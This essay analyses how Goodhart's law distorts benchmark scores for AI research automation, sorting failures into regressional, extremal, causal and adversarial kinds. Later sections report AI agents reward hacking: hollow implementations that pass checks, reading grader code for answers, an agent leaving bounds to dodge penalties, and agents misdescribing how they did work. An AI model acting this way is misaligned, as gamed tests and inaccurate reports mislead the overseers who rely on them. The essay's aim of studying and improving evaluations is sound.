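# Four kinds of Goodhart failure in the scores that measure AI research automation

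## What research-automation scores measure and how developers optimise them

Language models can do some of a machine-learning researcher's work, such as writing code, starting training runs and reading the results, and the companies that build them want them to do much more. To measure a model's progress, developers and outside evaluators give it a task suite, which is a fixed set of machine-learning engineering or research tasks with an automatic or rubric-based scoring rule. A research-automation score is a task-suite result that people read as evidence of how much of AI research the model could do.

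Laboratories treat these scores as an early warning, but they also want the ability the scores are meant to measure and work hard to raise it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If the law applies here, a score could rise much more than the model's research improves. Less obviously, the research could improve faster than the score shows.

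### The warning the scores should give

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe the main fear as a loop in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems find further improvements. Many copies would work in parallel around the clock, for as long as there are chips to run them. This would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but it could also produce dangerous abilities before the defences against them are ready, and leave fewer people who understand how the newest systems were developed. They say the evidence for such a loop is still limited, which is one reason to want good measurements.

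Several AI companies have written safety frameworks, which tie particular abilities to particular precautions. Two teams at OpenAI offer their benchmarks, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) and *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), as measures for the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, so OpenAI is also trying to build the ability these benchmarks are meant to detect.

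The alarm should track research ability, meaning how well a system does real AI research, including choosing questions and judging results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide this research into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (including writing the code and collecting the data), running the experiments, and analysing the results.

### The suites and how they score a model

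MLE-bench tests a fairly narrow kind of engineering. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues took 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The entrant is an agent, which is a model run inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The agent gets the competition's description and data, has up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, and submits a file of predictions. The grader scores the file against answers the agent has not seen and works out where that score would have ranked among the human entrants. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that earn a bronze medal or better. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% when a thousand or more teams entered the competition, and in the top 40% when fewer than a hundred did. In 2024 the best combination the researchers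 tried, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold for Kaggle problems, reached 16.9%.

That figure is out of date, but a current one is hard to establish. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in 85.71% of competitions, which is six out of seven. The test used one run on each of seven competitions, taken from the 22 that MLE-bench rates lowest in complexity. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 competitions but does not compare its results with the public MLE-bench leaderboard, on the grounds that entries there follow different run conventions and average over several runs. The rise since 2024 is surely large, but these results don't show how large it would be on the full suite under 2024 conditions.

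RE-Bench, from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, consists of seven open-ended research-engineering problems in which the agent tries to maximise a score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rate each problem at eight hours of human work and count an agent as successful if it matches the average score of human experts who worked for seven to nine hours. However, how agents compare with people depends heavily on the time budget. Starace and colleagues point out that on most of the problems the agent has a scoring function, so it can measure its progress exactly while it works.

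PaperBench tests work closer to what a research assistant might do. The agent must replicate one of 20 AI papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning without looking at the original code. It writes its own code and a script that should regenerate the results, and the evaluators run that script on a fresh machine to tell real outputs from numbers the agent typed in. Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Together the rubrics contain 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, covering whether the code looks right, whether it ran and whether the results match. Another language model judges each criterion, and a weighted average gives the replication score. Compared with human graders, this judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of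 three papers, people with or working towards PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant, grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it in 2025. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, cite a score of 93.0% that the Qwen team at Alibaba reports for Qwen3.8-Max, and note that even a near-perfect result on this variant leaves execution and results untested. Developers might quote Code-Dev scores because the full benchmark is expensive. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of running PaperBench in full once, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, at about $832, and names this cost as a limit on repeating the evaluation.

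*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether an agent can invent a research method. It takes five prominent conference papers from 2025 and keeps the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that each paper compared itself with, but removes the new method that the paper proposed. The agent must devise its own method, run the experiments and beat the older methods on the paper's own metric, across 39 sub-tasks. The score divides the agent's result by that of the removed method, so 1.0 means parity with the published work. An agent running on GPT-5 completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks and beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the published method. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both models from 2025, likewise did well occasionally but were generally unreliable.

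METR's time horizon works differently, since it pools tasks of many lengths and reports a duration. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, the RE-Bench problems among them, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest take a person a second or so. One that takes about eight hours is to speed up a Python program for testing financial trades by writing code for a graphics processor. The team then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve:

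p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people time t, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the agent itself takes. In early 2025 the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, and when Chan, Padarath and colleagues wrote a year later, the longest 80% horizon was 1 hour and 10 minutes.

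Laboratories also keep tests of their own. Starace and colleagues held back an extra set of papers for internal use, and OpenAI publishes figures on how its staff use agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI researchers have agents write code and run experiments, often several at once, while people set the priorities and assess the results. A private test has the advantage that outsiders can't train a model on it, but they can't check it either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies could omit weak results or report them selectively. Laboratories also revise their tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, the company cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because graders, datasets and policies change over time. The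 caution concerns safety tests, but scores on research tasks would have the same problem if a laboratory kept revising the tasks.

### The parts of research that the suites leave out

Chan, Padarath and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely omit generating and ranking research ideas. In MLE-bench, the competition's organisers chose the question and the metric. In PaperBench, the paper's authors had the idea and helped decide which parts of it matter. ResearchGym comes closest to an exception, but the question, rival methods and metric for each task also come from a published paper. None of these benchmarks measures whether a system can tell which questions are worth six months of work.

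How much this omission matters depends on where a system is weakest, and models of 2025 seem to have been weakest elsewhere. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave some agents a short description of the deleted method's core idea. This hint should have helped a great deal if a lack of ideas was holding the agents back, but even those that implemented the idea finished below the older methods. The team concluded that execution limited the agents more than ideas did. The agents' ideas were also limited. In more than 20 runs on one task, which involved teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, every agent arrived at the same method under a different name. As agents get better at execution, the untested stage will matter more.

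In the same 2026 survey, Chan, Padarath and colleagues list further limits of benchmarks. Real research has ambiguous aims, and its horizons are longer and its feedback messier than any benchmark's. Tasks from public sources can leak into training data. Results vary with the scaffold and set-up, and scores on benchmark suites soon reach their ceiling, after which the suites no longer separate one model from the next. The suites also test agents alone, although people and agents may do much of the work together. Chan, Padarath and colleagues conclude that raw scores can show that automation is getting closer but might not show how far off it is.

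Lin and colleagues built 75 tasks from working sessions on researchers' own projects. Each task starts from a real request made partway through a session, and the agent gets the project folder as it stood then, including old drafts and failed attempts. In one task, the agent had to repair a broken training program. Two attempts got training running again, but one of them changed how the program handled coordinates and labels, contrary to the method in the paper the project was following. That attempt passed 16 of 20 checks, and the other passed all 20. A benchmark that tested only whether the program worked would have passed both.

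Over the whole suite, three models each passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested delivery and general good practice. The same deliveries passed 28.4% to 40.0% of the time when the checklist also covered earlier decisions and the contents of the workspace. Two of the models were less than half a point apart on the short checklist but more than 11 points apart on the full one. This gap is more informative than the drop, since a longer checklist can only lower a pass rate. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of the seven models tested, passed 66.2% of tasks in full.

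### Three ways to raise a score

The simplest way to optimise a score is selection, which means choosing among existing models, checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) or runs by their score, without changing them. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found that o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and that the same model won medals in 34.1% when a medal in any of eight attempts counted. On ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent's results averaged 0.39 of the published result, and the same agent's best-of-three results averaged 0.76.

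A developer can also intervene, that is, change a model or its surroundings so that the score rises. The obvious way is training, because an automatic grader gives every attempt the score that reinforcement learning needs. Garikaparthi and colleagues, who built ResearchGym as a standard environment for running agents, mention that its records of agents' work could help in making training data. Training on the tasks can also happen by accident. Successful Kaggle solutions and the original code for almost all the PaperBench papers are public, so a model trained on a large part of the web may have seen the answers.

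Changing the scaffold is also an intervention, even though the model stays the same. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds, and it won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% and 8.7% of Kaggle competitions. The best scaffold, AIDE, was designed specifically for Kaggle. On PaperBench, Starace and colleagues changed the prompts and removed the agent's option to stop early, which raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. Evaluators use elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, because a low-effort test understates what the model can do. But they can't tell from the score alone whether a new scaffold has uncovered a general ability or merely fitted the model to one kind of task.

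Agents also optimise their scores by searching during a run. AIDE has the model write a solution, test it, and branch off improved versions until 24 hours have passed or it has produced 500 of them. The effect of this search depends heavily on what the agent can see of its score. On MLE-bench, it can check only whether its file is valid and has to estimate its accuracy from the data it has. PaperBench hides the rubric. ResearchGym lets the agent call the grader, and RE-Bench supplies the scoring function on most problems, so on these two suites the agent can directly optimise the score that the evaluators will report. Human researchers also work by trial and error, but Kwa and colleagues remark that realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring.

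A laboratory may combine all three methods by training on the tasks, keeping the checkpoint that does best, and putting it in a scaffold that searches for a high-scoring answer.

### The gap between score and ability

Write S for a model's score and A for its research ability. Let f stand for the relation between the two before anyone optimised the score, so that f(S) is the ability a score of S used to imply. Then

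gap = f(S) − A

The score overstates ability when the gap is positive and understates it when the gap is negative.

The relation f converts between a percentage of medals and a level of research ability, which have no common unit, so that one can be subtracted from the other. f also has to stay fixed. If evaluators re-estimated the relation from the newest models after each round of optimisation, it would fit those models on average however optimisation had changed them, and the gap would shrink to zero by construction.

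Suppose a laboratory tests ten models on a suite before anyone has trained on it. It also gives each model a sample of real projects from its own research queue and counts the share that its researchers accept without redoing the work. The accepted share turns out to be half the suite score, so a model that scores 40% gets 20% of its projects accepted. After a year of optimisation, a new model scores 80%, and the old relation predicts that researchers will accept 40% of its projects. If they accept 25%, the gap between the predicted and actual shares is plus 15 points. The new model is still better at research than the one that scored 40%, but by much less than its score suggests. If they accept 55%, the gap is minus 15 points and the score understates the improvement, perhaps because the grader rejects good but unusual solutions.

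No laboratory has published anything like that first step for the suites above. It is hard because research ability needs a measure separate from the suite, and real projects take months and need experts to judge them. The suites instead have human results on the same tasks. Those show how a model compares with a person on PaperBench, but a person who scores 41.4% there can also choose a topic and notice a suspicious result, and a model with the same score may be able to do neither. There was also no clean period before optimisation began, because developers were already training models to write code when the first of these suites appeared in 2024.

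The closest thing to a fixed relation is between two benchmark scores. For o1, Starace and colleagues found that the full PaperBench score was roughly 0.45 times the Code-Dev score plus 5 points. The correlation was 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Applied to Qwen3.8-Max's Code-Dev score of 93.0%, the formula gives a full score of about 47%. There is little reason to trust this estimate, because the formula describes o1, which averaged only 43.4% on Code-Dev, and even a perfect formula would only predict another benchmark score.

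Kwa and colleagues moved closer to real work by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks of equal length, though the trend over time was similar for messier and less messy tasks. They also tested agents on METR's own code changes, which took contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rate matched what the contractors' times would predict but was lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on whose completion times are used to calculate it. The team has more confidence in the slope of its trend than in any single model's horizon, but a gap calculation needs the single model's horizon.

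## The four mechanisms and how to tell them apart

### From a throwaway line to a taxonomy

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks started setting targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Each country chose the monetary aggregate (one way of adding up cash and bank deposits) that had kept the most stable relationship with national income until then. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdowns were most extreme for the targeted aggregates. In a line he meant to be humorous and throwaway, he told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern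 later gave the law its popular wording about measures that become targets.

The British case is more complicated than the slogan. Goodhart (2014) describes it in *Competition and Credit Control* from memory and from the Bank of England's files. Until 1971 the main banks ran a cartel that kept the difference between their lending and deposit rates constant. Because this spread had never changed, economists had no data on how a change would affect the money supply. The 1971 reform ended both the cartel and the official ceilings on lending. Banks then competed for market share by paying depositors more while keeping loan rates low. At times the spread turned negative, so a company could make money by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan in another. M3, a broad measure of money that includes such deposits, grew at an annual rate of almost 30% over six months of 1973. Goodhart thought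 much of this growth was artificial and meant little for the real economy. M1, a narrower measure, stayed close to what the earlier equations predicted. The Bank's 1974 study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, found the same difference between M1 and M3.

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that people were using the name "Goodhart's law" for at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed his list into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which they revised in 2019. They use the term "regulator" for whoever uses the measure to steer something.

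Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting on an imperfect score also selects for its error. Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Being tall helps, but he says the best player is 6'3" and a random seven-footer would probably play worse. Likewise, the model at the top of a research leaderboard is probably both good and a bit lucky.

In extremal Goodhart, the score reaches a range where its relation to the goal differs from the one observed before. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so he would have struggled to play at all. Similarly, if people have compared a benchmark suite with real research only at scores below 50%, they can't be confident about what a score of 95% means.

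Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the score without a matching gain in the goal. Someone who notices that good basketball players are tall won't become taller by practising basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and then builds so many that they alter the wind.

In adversarial Goodhart, a person, company, AI system or other agent pursuing its own goals acts on the score and breaks the score's link to the intended goal. For example, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

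In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal mechanism. He pointed out that choosing between algorithms by their test results doesn't change the algorithms, so causal Goodhart can't arise from that choice. Laboratories now also train on such results, which makes an example much easier to find.

The sorting is worth doing because his remedies differ by mechanism. If the problem is only regressional, one should still pick the highest scorer, but use a second measure with independent errors to estimate how good it is. If it is extremal, one should pick a high score that is within the range of familiar cases. To avoid causal Goodhart, one can choose among existing options, or check before intervening that raising the score would advance the goal. He suggested little against adversaries beyond keeping the measure secret, which he expected to fail against a superintelligent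 one.

### Sorting a failure

The model in the earlier example scores 80% on a suite. The old relation predicts that researchers will accept 40% of its projects, but they accept 25%. Which mechanism caused the shortfall?

Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the failure disappears when one samples high scorers without intervening. In this example, that means finding models that reached 80% without training on the suite or similar tasks, and giving them the same projects. If researchers accept about 40% of the models' work, the old relation still holds at that score and the training produced the gap. If these models also fall short, the training can't be the whole explanation. There may be no such models at the frontier. A laboratory could approximate the test by training two copies of a model, one on suite-like tasks and the other on something else, then comparing how much their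 scores and their real work improved.

One can also describe training as a kind of selection, in which the training process picks the best-scoring model from all possible versions. Garrabrant seems to have something like this in mind when he classes many cases of overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers) as extremal Goodhart. Both descriptions are legitimate, but calling training an intervention is more useful for research-automation scores, because the laboratory started with a particular model and changed it, and could have used the same computing time for something else.

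The sampling check does not rule out regressional or extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant separates them using a joint normal distribution, in which score and ability each follow a bell curve and plotting one against the other gives an oval cloud. If the correlation between them is 0.8, a model that scores two standard deviations above average will, on average, have an ability only 1.6 standard deviations above average. This shortfall is regressional Goodhart. The same proportion holds at every score, so extremal Goodhart never appears in this distribution.

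An evaluator can therefore calculate the shortfall that the ordinary correlation predicts and compare it with the actual one. If several untrained models score two standard deviations above average but their abilities are only 0.5 standard deviations above, the relation between score and ability has probably changed at the top. One such model isn't enough evidence, because individual models can land far from the average even in a well-behaved distribution.

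The last check is whether another agent, with a goal different from the regulator's, has acted on the score. If so, the failure is adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that such an agent can make regressional error worse, push the score into an extreme range, or intervene on its causes, so we still need one of the other three labels to describe how the measure failed.

### One act of training, two regulators

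In the most common case, which is also the hardest to classify, a laboratory trains its model on research-like tasks, the suite score doubles, and the model's real research improves by much less. Manheim and Garrabrant touch on the same difficulty in a footnote to their example of a teacher who changes test scores. They count this as causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but as a different case if the teacher is an agent.

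From its own point of view, the laboratory is the regulator. It wants research ability and uses the score to steer its model, but its intervention moved the score more than the ability. This is causal Goodhart. The sampling check confirms it, because the gap between score and ability would not have opened if the laboratory had only chosen among existing models.

An official or outside researcher may read the same score as an alarm. They train nothing and only look at which models score highly. That kind of sampling is supposed to make a causal failure disappear, but the gap remains because every high-scoring model they can look at has already been through some laboratory's training. For them, the laboratory is an agent with its own goals acting on their measure, so the failure is adversarial and happens through the causal intervention.

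The definition of an adversarial failure requires only that the agent's goals differ from the regulator's, not that the agent means to deceive. The British banks wanted customers and had no particular wish to confuse anyone about M3. A laboratory may sincerely want a model that does good research and still make the score less reliable as a warning to the public, partly because a misleading score harms the laboratory less. Its staff work with the model every day and will notice if it is worse than the suite suggests, while outsiders may have little besides the score. The laboratory may also have reasons to want either a high or a low score, since a high score may impress customers but may also trigger expensive precautions under a safety framework.

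The laboratory can also occupy both roles at once, since companies write their own safety frameworks. One team may train towards a suite that another team uses as a warning. Goodhart noticed something similar among public authorities, which often want to show that they have met their own targets and may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate in order to do so.

A laboratory that finds a causal gap can change what it trains on. The public can't, so it has to rely on things like tests whose tasks the laboratory has never seen, or evidence other than the score.

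### Objections to the categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, contains the most useful criticism of the scheme. Its author argues that regressional Goodhart isn't what the law was about, that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that the list mixes statistical definitions with one about agents.

One objection to regressional Goodhart is that the name "Goodhart" should be kept for failures that go beyond the unavoidable error of any imperfect measure. If taller basketball players are better on average at every height, someone who selects by height will miss the best player, but height is still as good a measure at seven feet as it was at six. The author would rather not call this a Goodhart failure.

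In the British episode, the authorities changed the rules, the spread moved outside the range of existing data, and banks and companies pursued their own profits, so one can make a case for the causal, extremal and adversarial mechanisms. The regressional mechanism doesn't fit, because nobody was misled by picking a lucky reading of M3. Garrabrant calls the adversarial mechanism the primary one behind Goodhart's original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart first discussed.

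Goodhart's later work also treats the law as a matter of manipulation. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it. People then bear some cost to inflate their inputs and get a better prediction. When that cost depends only on the size of the manipulation, everyone inflates a given input by the same amount. The predictions still rank people correctly but are all too high, and a statistician who knows the costs can subtract the excess. If research-automation scores worked like this, a leaderboard could rank the models correctly while overstating how close they are to doing research. Outsiders would have difficulty correcting the scores because they don't know what it costs each laboratory to raise one.

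The objection is only half right about the gap defined earlier. If f gives the average ability that went with each score, it already allows for ordinary luck, so picking the top model from a group that had one attempt each opens no gap on average. But if f came from models with one attempt each, and a developer now gives a model eight attempts and reports the best, the score rises while the model stays the same. Selecting for error has then broken the old relation between score and ability, which is a Goodhart failure even on the strict reading. Developers do report results this way, so the category is worth keeping here.

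The complaint that the adversarial category is too broad is stronger. It covers a company that publishes only its good results, a company that trains on the test's tasks and a model that finds the answer file, and these need quite different responses. The post's author, who came to accept the category on reflection, suggests ways to divide it. In some cases the reward itself favours the wrong final outcome. In others the outcome with the highest reward is fine, but the incentives on the way to it are bad. One agent learning to navigate a room discovered that walking out of bounds ended the session without a penalty. Staying inside mostly earned negative reward, so it learned to leave quickly. The author also suggests a class for corrupted information, and wonders whether it should include executives who inflate earnings reports to collect bonuses.

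*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two regimes by whether the agent makes its work harder to evaluate. In the "Goodhart regime", the agent moves effort from things the evaluators don't check to things they do, and the evaluation is unaffected. Evaluators can reduce the problem by checking more, as Lin and colleagues did when they lengthened their checklist. In the "Campbell regime", the agent produces work that is harder to assess accurately. The paper offers only conjectures about this regime, but it seems a natural worry for research, where a long and fluent analysis can take an expert days to check.

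Manheim replied to the post that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failure modes, caused by misaligned goals or failures of coordination. If that's right, the broad category does little harm as long as people say which agent caused the failure and how. A usable diagnosis would be "the laboratory, by training on the tasks" rather than just "adversarial."

This also largely answers the complaint about mixing statistics with agents, which the author has mostly dropped after concluding that no single formalism fits. The author still worries that when categories are defined in different terms, it is hard to show that they don't overlap and that they cover every case. The four categories do overlap, as the laboratory case shows, and Garrabrant never claimed that the list was complete. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) offers an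 alternative, classifying failures by outcome. This helps in judging how bad a failure is, but repairing a score also requires knowing what went wrong.

### How the labels drift

Later writers often keep the four names but change the definitions. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) built a small detector for reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend to reward. They used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents working on command-line tasks. In many of these records, the agent passes the automatic check by exploiting it. At the end of the paper, they sort the kinds of exploit in Terminal-Wrench into Manheim and Garrabrant's categories because, they argue, each category implies a different remedy.

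They define extremal Goodhart as optimisation past the point where more of it makes the real outcome worse. They include hollow implementations, which satisfy the check without doing the work (2,243 records), and output spoofing in this category. They label an agent adversarial when it reads the checking program's source code to extract the expected answers.

Under the 2018 definitions, all of these exploits look like cobra effects. The agent earns a reward for passing, and it finds a way to pass without doing the task. Extremal Goodhart requires the score to enter an unusual range, but the reward in this dataset is binary, and a real solution earns the same reward as an exploit. Belenky and colleagues could answer that the agent's effort was extreme, even if the score wasn't. But the prompt encouraged these agents to hack, so their exploits are poor evidence of what happens as optimisation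 gradually increases.

The choice of label has practical consequences. For extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant advises stopping short of the highest scores, which would do nothing about a hollow program that passes on the first attempt, whereas a better check might catch it. But moving every exploit into the adversarial category loses distinctions that Belenky and colleagues wanted to keep, as one would expect from the complaint about breadth. Their records would be more informative if each listed the route the agent took as well as the category.

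*The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses the regressional label more broadly than usual. An agent that has promised to read each file individually may instead read them all in one batch, and its written reply can be the same either way. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text which had happened. Training on ratings of the text can therefore improve the agent's replies without improving its behaviour. The paper calls this regressional because the correlation between the reward and the true objective breaks down at the optimum.

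Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional mechanism needs only ordinary error in the score, because selecting for high scores also selects for that error. Training that improves what the agent writes but not what it does fits their causal category better. Someone who accepted the regressional label might hire more raters to average out the noise, but this wouldn't fix the problem because all of them would be reading the same text.

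## Regressional Goodhart: picking the best of many noisy scores

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a laboratory reports the highest of several versions' scores, because the highest score is partly due to luck. It requires neither cheating nor training on the test. Unlike the other three mechanisms, it has a simple formula for the size of the error.

### How much of a high score is real

Manheim and Garrabrant write the model as M = G + noise, where M is the measured score, G is the quantity the regulator wants, and the noise is a random error that follows a bell curve. Suppose that G also follows a bell curve across the candidates, and that the noise averages zero and is unrelated to G. The problem is to find the best estimate of G for a candidate that scores m.

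With two bell curves, the best guess lies on a straight line, and the slope of that line is the covariance of G and M (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of M (the square of its standard deviation). G and the noise are unrelated, so all that G and M have in common is G itself, and their covariance is simply Var(G). The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(noise). With μ as the candidates' average, this gives

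E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

The fraction is always below one, so the best guess is closer to the average than the score is. Statisticians call this shrinkage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models optimised against an imperfect automatic judge, derives the same formula. It interprets the fraction as the share of the optimisation that goes into the real goal, while the rest goes into selecting noise.

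In an invented example, a laboratory tests each of twenty checkpoints once. Their true scores, the averages they would get over endless testing, have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise in a single test has a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances are 4 and 9, so the measured scores have a variance of 13 and a standard deviation of about 3.6. The highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning checkpoint scores about 6.7 points above average. Only 4/13 of that lead is real, or about 2.1 points, so the winner's measured score is about 4.7 points higher than its true score.

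If the laboratory tests each checkpoint four times and averages the results, the noise falls to 1.5 points. The winner's average is then about 4.7 points above the mean, of which 3.0 are real, so the overstatement falls to about 1.7. The laboratory also gets a better model, because the checkpoint it would pick from single tests is truly only 2.1 points above the mean. A perfect test would find one 3.7 points above the mean. Testing four times takes 80 test runs instead of 20.

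The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a thousand checkpoints and one test each, the winner scores about 11.7 points above average but is truly 3.6 above. That overstatement is less than double the one with twenty checkpoints.

### Where the noise comes from

Research suites are small. If a model would pass half of all possible MLE-bench-style tasks, its score on a random 75 of them would have a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. On seven tasks, the number in RE-Bench, it would be 19 points. All the checkpoints take the same tasks, so they share some of this luck, and the shared part doesn't affect which one scores highest. But one checkpoint may happen to have learned a trick that three of the tasks need, which raises its score relative to the others.

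A few tasks can also change a time horizon substantially. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon without the publicly available tasks, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects the noise in a result that depends on so few tasks.

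Agents' results on the same task also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 software-engineering tasks. A score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for this suite in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Many published improvements are about that size.

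Noise is less likely to change a ranking when the differences between scores are large. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, ran eight agents three times on each task. The leading agent, Hy4-Preview, came first in all three rounds, although its score varied widely (34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%). The agents in the middle of the table changed order between rounds. So noise is a bigger problem for choosing among checkpoints of one model, which are nearly equal, than for comparing models from different companies.

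Results from *AgentLens* (2026), a coding suite that combines a judge's marks with formal checks, suggest that language-model graders add less noise than the agents they grade. Five repeats with the same model had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. About 60% of the variance came from whether the agent reached a state that passed the formal checks, and half of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. These results cover one model on one suite, and PaperBench relies much more on its judge. A judge that always prefers a certain style of code is a different problem, because it will make the same mistake in every repeat.

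The error bars on METR's time horizons are wide. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve. The older, smaller task suite had given 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. Both estimates predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. One of the method's main authors wrote about the older estimate in a METR note (2026), saying they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author added that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks.

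The task lengths that METR uses to calculate a horizon also have a regressional effect, which can inflate a model's score even when nobody picked the model for a lucky result. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Tasks rank among the longest in the suite partly because someone overestimated them, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

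### Publishing the winner

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the top score on a public leaderboard overstates the leading model's performance. They repeatedly resampled a benchmark's tasks and ranked the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries were tied for the lead at 79.2%, the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were close enough to the lead to belong in the top group. Across 14 benchmarks, the overstatement at the top ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from sampling noise. Cutting it in half takes about four times as many tasks.

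A developer can also pick its best score in private. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, which is a chat leaderboard, not a research suite. People vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many private variants and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, although they disclose this and describe their methods in detail.

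They also tried the practice themselves. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The error bars were about 20 points either way, so a difference of this size is expected from chance. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, and some of that difference may be real. Their simulations of how much a company gains are harder to use, because the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

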